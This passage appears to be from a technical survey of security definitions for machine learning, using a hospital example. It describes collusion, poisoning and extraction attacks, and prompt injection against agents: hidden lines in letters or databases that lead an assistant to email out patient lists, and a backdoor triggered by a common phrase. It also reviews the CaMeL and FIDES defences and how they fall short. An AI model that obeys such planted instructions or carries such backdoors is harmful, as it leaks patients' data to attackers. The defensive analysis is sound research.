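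Collusion could still matter if queries were limited. If the hospital allowed each account 10,000 queries, two clients who pooled their answers would have 20,000. To measure the benefit, an experiment would have to compare the pair with one client who makes the best use he can of 10,000 queries. A second comparison, with one client who has 20,000 queries, would show whether the pair gained anything beyond the extra queries.

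The guideline has the same problem. It excludes what the client already has, but Duddu and colleagues count him as having a good imitation of the model only if he has its weights, even though a client with enough queries can make one without the weights.

The reconstruction experiments have a better baseline because the second attacker could not see the gradients. Any improvement therefore depends on information he could not have collected himself.

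### A candidate definition

None of these papers defines how much an attacker gains from collusion. The definition below is a proposal made here, not a published result, and nobody has tested it. Let A and B be attackers from two classes, each with stated powers, such as the number of records A may forge and the number of queries B may make. The game has four steps:

1. A acts within his powers, before or after the hospital trains the model.
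2. A sends B a message, which may contain anything he has seen.
3. B acts within his own powers and gives an answer.
4. The rules of B's game decide whether he wins.

The gain from collusion is

Gain = sup over (A, B) of Pr[B wins when A acts and sends a message] − sup over B of Pr[B wins when A does nothing]

The first term is the pair's best chance of success, and the second is B's best chance alone. If A's class includes an attacker who does nothing, the gain cannot be negative.

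A can help by acting or by sending a message. In the nearest-neighbour attack, a clinic's forged scans can raise a client's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1 without any message during the run. In the earlier example with 1,000 secret image filters, one client's message alone raised the other's chance from 0.001 to 1.

If B can do everything A can and still have enough queries left for his own attack, the gain is zero, because B can carry out A's part himself and then continue as if he had received the message. In the extraction experiment, the gain would therefore be zero if both clients had unlimited queries, however large the difference in the table.

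The hospital can be unsafe even when the gain is small. If B always wins alone, help cannot improve his success, so the gain is zero. The hospital needs a bound on the first term, the pair's success, but a union guarantee for B's game bounds only the second term, B's success alone.

### Which proofs survive

Differential privacy still limits membership inference when the attackers collude. Let S be the honest records other than the patient's, P the forged records and z the patient's record. The training sets with and without her still differ in one record, so for every set O of outcomes,

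Pr[M(S ∪ P ∪ {z}) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S ∪ P) ∈ O] + δ

This holds for every P, which is why Tramèr and colleagues say that private training protects a record in any dataset, including a poisoned one. With δ = 0 and ε = 5, no pair of attackers could identify more than 15% of members while wrongly identifying 0.1% of outsiders as members, so the 59% in their experiment would be impossible. Poisoning could still help within this bound, for example by doubling the share of members an attack identifies from 7% to 14%.

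The argument assumes that the forged records do not depend on whether the patient's record is in the training set. A clinic that knew whether it was could choose its forgeries accordingly, but it could also tell the client directly. The argument also assumes that the message contains nothing about the patient beyond what the private algorithm released. In the reconstruction experiments, the first attacker saw gradients. If clinics send gradients without noise, an ε computed for the finished model does not limit what that attacker can pass on, so the guarantee has to cover every message the clinics send, as in the definition of Allouah and colleagues.

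Tramèr and colleagues also tried a simpler defence that caps how much any one image can contribute to the training loss. A moderate cap made the attack with mislabelled copies much weaker, but the ordinary membership attack still worked. A very tight cap made the ordinary attack little better than guessing, but poisoning could still triple the share of members identified. The tight cap also raised the model's error from 9% to 13%. Without a proof that holds for every dataset, the hospital has to test a defence like this again for each new way of poisoning.

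Differential privacy gives no guarantee against the attack on a whole population, just as it gives none against other kinds of distribution inference. Chase and colleagues expect differentially private training to help only by making the classifier less accurate.

A proof that assumes random, honest data can fail even if nobody forges a record. The bound on membership advantage was 0.01 for the published count of smokers among 10,000 patients. Suppose the clinics that supplied 9,900 of the records tell a client how many of those patients smoke. If he subtracts that number from the published count, the result covers only the other 100 patients, and the bound rises to 0.1.

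Test-time certificates hold regardless of what the evader knows, so a message from another client cannot invalidate them, although poisoning can still make the certified label wrong. PECAN's joint certificate also holds, because sharing information does not raise its limits on what the clinics and the client may change.

A bound on model extraction has to count the queries of all the colluding clients together. The defence may also need changing. Suppose the hospital adds one secret number to all of a client's answers, drawing it separately for each account from a distribution with mean zero. A single client cannot average this shift away by sending more queries, but if 100 clients upload the same scans and average their answers, the variance of the shift falls by a factor of 100. Using the same shift for every account would prevent this, but then one client who worked out the number could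 tell the others.

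## One security definition for a language-model system

The guarantees so far mostly concern models that return a label or a number, so anyone who knows the right answer can check whether an attacker has won. Suppose the hospital adds an assistant built on a language model, a network trained to continue text. The assistant reads letters from clinics, answers staff questions and sends email. Clinics can poison its training data and outsiders can tamper with what it reads, just as with the scan classifier, but nobody has an exact test for which of its answers are harmful.

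### Why free text breaks the earlier definitions

The hospital's first claim about its classifier had a winning condition (a wrong label) and a limit on the attacker (changes of at most r per pixel). *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on language models usually has neither. Developers want a model to be helpful and harmless, but no formula decides whether a paragraph is harmful, so researchers often ask a second language model to judge. Many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that fools the model can also fool the judge. And if a defence uses the same judge to block harmful answers, it gets a perfect score even though it misses everything the judge misses.

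A limit on the attacker is also harder to justify for a language model. For scans, a limit makes sense because the right label depends on the scan. If a fraudster swaps a healthy scan for one with a real tumour, the classifier is correct when it reports a tumour. Instructions for making a poison are unacceptable whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the attacker write any prompt, and sometimes let him retrain the model too. Some attacks then succeed trivially, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful paragraph that the attacker typed in himself.

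Privacy definitions have a different problem because they assume that the training data consists of separate records. Rando and colleagues point out that a model can learn the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and fan discussions without training on the book. Similarly, a patient's diagnosis may appear in her record, a referral letter and several emails. A proof about removing one document therefore gives little assurance that the model won't reveal the diagnosis.

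Some researchers think that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards, are easier to stop than attacks on classifiers, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs while a classifier has to get every label right. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so it is still hard to specify which outputs the model should avoid. For scientific progress, they recommend studying narrow problems with exact definitions, though they warn that even defending against small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

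### One game for training and use

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, instead define a single game for the whole system and leave the meaning of harm open. Their game covers any system that learns in r rounds and then answers requests. The hospital's assistant might have two rounds, one on general text and one on letters from clinics with suitable replies. The game goes like this:

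1. In each round, the challenger draws training data from the "source", a store of all available data.
2. If the rules allow, the attacker looks at the model so far and replaces that round's data. The challenger then trains the model.
3. After the last round, the attacker chooses a prompt, which is the user's request, and a context, which is any other text the model reads, such as a letter.
4. The model produces a result.
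5. The attacker wins if the result is unacceptable and he did not win trivially.

A set of flags, called ATK, specifies what the attacker may do.

| Flag | What it allows |
|---|---|
| See model | Inspect the model after a given round |
| Inject in learning | Replace the training data of a given round |
| Inject in inference | Choose the context, which is otherwise empty |
| Black box | Query the finished model before choosing the prompt and context |

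Two yes-or-no tests, called predicates, decide who wins. The first, φ(prompt, context, result), is true if the result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. The second, ψ, takes the record of the whole game as input and is true if the win was trivial. In Villa and colleagues' example of a trivial win, an attacker trains the model on the claim that elephants can fly, then asks it whether they can.

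Even without an attacker, the assistant sometimes gives unacceptable answers. Villa and colleagues call a system p-complete if its result is acceptable with probability at least p, and define

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

The system is ε-secure for a given ATK and ψ if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

The baseline 1 − p covers failures caused by hostile inputs as well as honest mistakes, because completeness has to hold for every efficient way of choosing the prompt and context without access to the trained model. An attacker whose only flag is "inject in inference" is therefore playing the completeness game and can have no positive advantage. Suppose a sentence circulating online makes the assistant misbehave 30% of the time. Then p is at most 0.7, and a clinic that pastes the sentence into a letter has an advantage of zero or less. A small ε is reassuring only if p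 is close to 1, because the attacker's total chance of success can be as high as 1 − p + ε.

### A poisoner and a prompt injector

For a poisoning clinic, ATK contains "inject in learning" for the second round. The clinic supplies letters that contain an unusual greeting, paired with replies saying that the patient needs no follow-up. Later, someone includes the greeting in a prompt about a patient who does need follow-up, and wins if the assistant says that the patient doesn't. The attacker remembers what he did during training, so he can represent a clinic and a client who agreed on the greeting beforehand. If ATK also contains "inject in inference", a bound on his success is a joint guarantee against a poisoner and someone who tampers with what the assistant reads.

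The meaning of this guarantee depends almost entirely on ψ, because the flag lets the attacker replace all of a round's data. If ψ never counts a win as trivial, the clinic can teach the assistant anything and hardly any system that learns from its data is secure, whereas every system is secure against poisoning if all wins after tampering count as trivial. Villa and colleagues say that ψ should depend on how the data changed and on the final exchange, but they give no formula. The hospital could cancel any win in which the attacker altered more than k records, which would restore the budget used in poisoning certificates. It would also have to show the attacker the original data, because in the printed game he replaces the data without seeing it.

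In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads while working for somebody else. Here ATK contains "inject in inference" and "black box". Suppose an outsider tests a thousand draft letters on the assistant and finds one that makes it email out the patient list 30% of the time. If p is 0.98, his advantage is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. In the game, he can also write the secretary's request, which a real outsider could not do. A bound on the advantage in this game therefore applies to real injectors too, but an assistant that resists every malicious letter could still fail the definition because a dishonest secretary can misuse it.

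Villa and colleagues say that their game unifies confidentiality, integrity and availability. It does not cover membership inference, because φ depends only on the prompt, the context and the result. An attacker wins the game only by producing an unacceptable result, but he can learn that a patient's record was in the training data from the model's weights, or from its confidence in an acceptable answer.

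### Does confidentiality rule out usefulness?

For the privacy of training data, Villa and colleagues use the differential-privacy game, in which the attacker tries to tell which of two records the challenger added. They claim to prove that this kind of confidentiality conflicts with usefulness. Their proof uses a classifier that learns from n labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs:

1. Assume that training works equally well if the names "cat" and "dog" swap meanings. Let p be the probability that the trained classifier labels a new picture correctly.
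2. Change the labels of the training pictures to the opposite name, one picture at a time. After n changes, the classifier has learned to call cats "dog", so it gives the originally correct label with probability at most 1 − p.
3. If no attacker can guess which version of one record was in the data with probability above 1/2 + ε, each change alters the probability of the correct label by at most 2ε.
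4. All n changes together alter it by at most 2nε, so p − (1 − p) ≤ 2nε.

This gives

p ≤ 1/2 + nε

In this formula, ε is the attacker's margin over random guessing, not the privacy parameter. If ε is negligible in the cryptographic sense, p is barely above 1/2 and the classifier is useless.

The conclusion does not hold for a constant margin. With 10,000 pictures, the bound is below 1 only if the margin is below 0.00005, which corresponds to a privacy parameter of about 0.0002. At a privacy parameter of 0.1, which is already strict, the margin can be 0.025, and the formula only limits p to at most 250.5.

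A simple example shows that privacy and usefulness are compatible at that level. Suppose all cats in the pictures have pointed ears and all dogs have floppy ones, so the classifier only has to learn which name matches which ears. The trainer counts the training pictures that pair pointed ears with "cat" or floppy ears with "dog". The count is 10,000 if the names have their usual meanings and zero if they are swapped. Changing one record changes the count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 10 gives differential privacy with a parameter of 0.1. The trainer then checks whether the noisy count is above 5,000. A mistake would require noise larger than 5,000 in size, which has probability e^(−500), so the private classifier is almost certain to be right.

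The theorem is therefore correct under its assumptions, but it rules out only a much stronger kind of privacy than differential privacy normally provides. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, for example, private training with a parameter of 3 still reached 98.1% accuracy on handwritten digits. Villa and colleagues recommend removing confidential data before training, training differently on it, or having φ reject answers that reveal it. These precautions may be sensible, but the theorem does not show that they are necessary.

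### Joining a generator and a filter

Villa and colleagues' other main result, Theorem 1, concerns a system of two models. A generator produces an answer, and a filter accepts or rejects it based on the request, the context and the answer itself. If the filter rejects the answer, the user gets an empty one. The generator is responsible for one requirement, such as usefulness, and the filter for another, such as harmlessness. The theorem states that if each model is complete and secure for its own requirement, the system is complete and secure for both.

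Let the generator have completeness p_G and security level ε_G, and the filter p_F and ε_F. The proof gives

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ (1 − p_G + ε_G) + (1 − p_F + ε_F)

If, without an attack, the generator fails on 2% of requests and the filter fails on 1%, the system works at least 97% of the time. With those failure rates, and with ε_G = 0.03 and ε_F = 0.04, an attacker succeeds at most 10% of the time.

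The theorem assumes that both parts are secure against the same set of attacker powers. This is a demanding assumption for the filter because the attacker also chooses the answer the filter judges, so the filter must be reliable on any text an efficient attacker can produce, not just on typical answers. A win also counts as trivial for the whole system if it is trivial against either part.

The proof sketch has a gap because it assumes that the system fails only if one of its parts fails. Suppose every answer the generator writes is useful but includes the patient's home address, which the hospital counts as harmful. The generator meets its requirement every time, and the filter is right to reject every answer. Both parts are perfect, so the theorem implies that the system is perfect, but users get only empty answers. The hospital could close the gap by counting an empty answer as useful,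 but then an assistant that refuses every request would also be perfect.

A weaker guarantee still holds if an empty answer counts as harmless. A harmful answer can then reach the user only if the filter wrongly accepts it, which in the example happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the generator does. To guarantee usefulness as well, the hospital would need an assumption about how often the generator's answers are harmless. That assumption would have to hold under attack, because an attacker who makes the generator write harmful text can cause the filter to reject it, leaving the user with an empty answer.

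Villa and colleagues state that φ cannot be implemented. The proof still holds, because it turns an attacker on the whole system into an attacker on one of its parts without computing φ. But without a program for φ, the hospital cannot run the game to measure p or ε. Doctors could grade a sample of answers, but that would estimate the average failure rate on the sampled requests, while the theorem requires a bound for the worst requests an attacker can find. The theorem therefore shows how the failure rates of the two parts add up, but not that either is small. A program for the filter's half of φ would itself be a perfect filter. Villa and colleagues also discuss a proof by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters cannot catch all harmful output from every model.

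### A rule that software can check

Prompt injection is a narrower problem of the kind Rando and colleagues recommend. The attacker often wants a specific action, such as an email to his own address, and anyone can check whether the system sent it. The hospital can therefore skip defining harm and require only that text from outsiders must not determine what the assistant does. The assistant is an agent, a system in which a language model can call tools, such as a program that sends email.

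Suppose a secretary asks the assistant to summarise the latest letter from a clinic and email the summary to Dr Patel. The letter contains a hidden instruction to email the patient list to an outside address. An ordinary agent processes the request and the letter as one text, so it may follow the hidden instruction.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed a system called CaMeL in 2025 to prevent this. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it splits the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code. In the hospital it would work like this:

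1. A privileged model reads the secretary's request and a description of the tools, but never the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, has it summarised and emails the summary to Dr Patel.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the letter.
3. A quarantined model, which cannot call any tools, writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps a label on every value that records where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy, which is a small program written in advance, checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

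The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model. It can spoil the summary but cannot add a second email to the program.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. It means that every run follows a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information. Whatever the letter contains, the assistant's sequence of tool calls is in P(u), the set of sequences that the program for request u allows. Software can enforce this condition, but not φ.

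Control-flow integrity covers which tools the assistant calls, and in which order, but not the values it passes to them. Suppose the secretary asks the assistant to send the summary to whichever doctor the letter names. An attacker can put his own address in the letter, and the assistant will follow the plan and email him the summary. The policies have to stop this, for example by blocking any email that would send patient data to someone not allowed to read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of an attack that CaMeL's policies block.

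### Planning one step at a time

CaMeL writes its whole program before it sees any data. FIDES, a system from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the main model plan one step at a time but hides untrusted text from it. For the same request, it goes like this:

1. The main model calls the tool that fetches the letter. FIDES labels the letter untrusted, stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
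2. The main model asks an isolated model to summarise the contents of the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The main model calls the email tool, giving Dr Patel as the recipient and the second variable as the text.
4. A policy checks that the model chose the call and the recipient without seeing untrusted text, and that Dr Patel may read everything that went into the summary.

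The labels combine automatically. If Dr Patel and the secretary may read the letter, and the secretary and Dr Lee may read a lab report, only the secretary may read a summary of both.

Some requests depend on a letter's contents, such as booking an appointment if the clinic asks for one. The main model can have the isolated model answer "yes" or "no" and then read the answer. The hospital can write a policy that allows a booking after the main model has received one untrusted bit, but not after it has received untrusted text of any length. A single bit is too short to carry an instruction, but an attacker can still choose the answer.

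Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the hospital's data that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. When the data is d₁, the assistant takes some sequence of steps. Let g be the function that applies those same steps to any state of the data. Then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public, so the assistant cannot copy a secret to a public place.

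The guarantee does not cover what someone could learn by seeing which actions the assistant takes. Suppose the secretary asks it to email the cleaners whenever a patient tests positive for an infection. The email might contain no patient data, but its arrival reveals that a patient tested positive. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because that would block almost every public action after the assistant has read anything secret. Their proof also treats the language model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing. The theorem covers only secrecy, and the rule that untrusted text must not lead to consequential actions depends on the policy check before each call.

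### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with instructions planted in the data that the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the language model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, 21 succeeded, because its main model could still open a variable and read the untrusted text. None succeeded against a simpler version that could never open variables, even without checks, but this version completed about 14 percentage points fewer tasks than FIDES without checks when there were no attacks. With the checks on, no attack on FIDES succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three, but the researchers inspected them and found no real breach.

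The result depends partly on the paper's data labelling, which treats a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A hospital could not label its data this way because it does not know which fields attackers will use. If it wrongly labelled a field as trusted, an attacker could use that field to give the assistant instructions.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked. Slack is a workplace messaging service.

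| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Full protection therefore reduced performance by about 34 percentage points. A stronger model, o1, narrowed the gap and raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on travel tasks. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle variables better. But a better model cannot recover all the loss, because some tasks conflict with the rule. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule forbids if the file is untrusted.

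### When protected agents instruct each other

More recent results for CaMeL show that a system of several agents can violate control-flow integrity even when each agent satisfies it. Suppose the hospital has one agent that reads letters, one that sends email and a coordinator that instructs both, each protected with CaMeL. The coordinator's program inserts the summary of the letter into a sentence asking the email agent to send it to Dr Patel. The email agent treats everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the summary and may follow a hidden instruction that survived from the letter.

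Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-5.2. A line planted in a database of job applicants led a notification agent to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent ran the same programs as they did without the attack. They also prove, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, that every system in which agents call each other as tools fails this way for some request if it has at least two agents and one source of untrusted text.

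Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which that model never receives. The interpreter blocks a call if its instruction depends on the output of any tool. The coordinator can ask the email agent to send the attached text to the attached recipient, but cannot put the summary into the instruction.

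They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 combinations of task and attack for each model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Language model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
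| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in individual agents did so by crossing from one agent's data into another's instructions. None of these tests used policies, so they measure only control-flow integrity.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes a single CaMeL agent's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance in multi-agent systems. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL by another 3.2. For the two strongest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a letter refers to test results in an attachment, and the program has no step for opening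 attachments, the assistant cannot add one.

With GPT-5.5, the hospital would accept this drawback for no visible benefit on the benchmark, since none of the 949 attacks worked even without CaMeL. But that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for attacks like these, and it doesn't measure how often better attacks would succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods broke every leading model on offer. The argument for using CaMeL is that its guarantee also covers future letters.

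### Attacks that stay within the plan

Neither system guarantees that the text it sends is true. A hidden line in the letter could make the quarantined model write that a patient needs no follow-up. The assistant would then email this summary to Dr Patel as planned, and the patient could be harmed. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted text in every email, but then the assistant could not send a summary of any outside letter. To allow summaries but reject false ones, the hospital would need a test of a summary's accuracy, which is part of what φ was supposed to supply.

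An attacker can also influence which of the plan's existing actions the system takes. For example, if the program books an urgent appointment whenever a letter describes an emergency, anyone who can send a letter can get an urgent appointment by describing one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation of control-flow integrity.

The software may also fall short of the definition. CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when a value depends on a step the program skipped. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the letter describes an emergency. If the letter doesn't, the value stays at "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though it depends on the letter's contents. Garby and colleagues identified this problem, and multi-CaMeL inherits it. The argument that untrusted data cannot enter an instruction relies on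 the interpreter catching every such dependency.

Both systems trust the user, so they do not stop a secretary who asks for the patient list in order to sell it. FIDES also explicitly trusts the language model, an assumption that can fail if a clinic has poisoned the model's training data. In CaMeL, a trigger hidden in a letter cannot set off a backdoor in the privileged model, because that model never reads the letter. But the clinic could choose a trigger that secretaries often type, such as "weekly summary", and train the model to respond with a program that emails out the patient list. The run would still satisfy control-flow integrity, because only the request and the trusted model determined the plan. A policy on who may read patient data would still deny the email if its labels are right and the policy is an ordinary program rather than another model the clinic could have poisoned.
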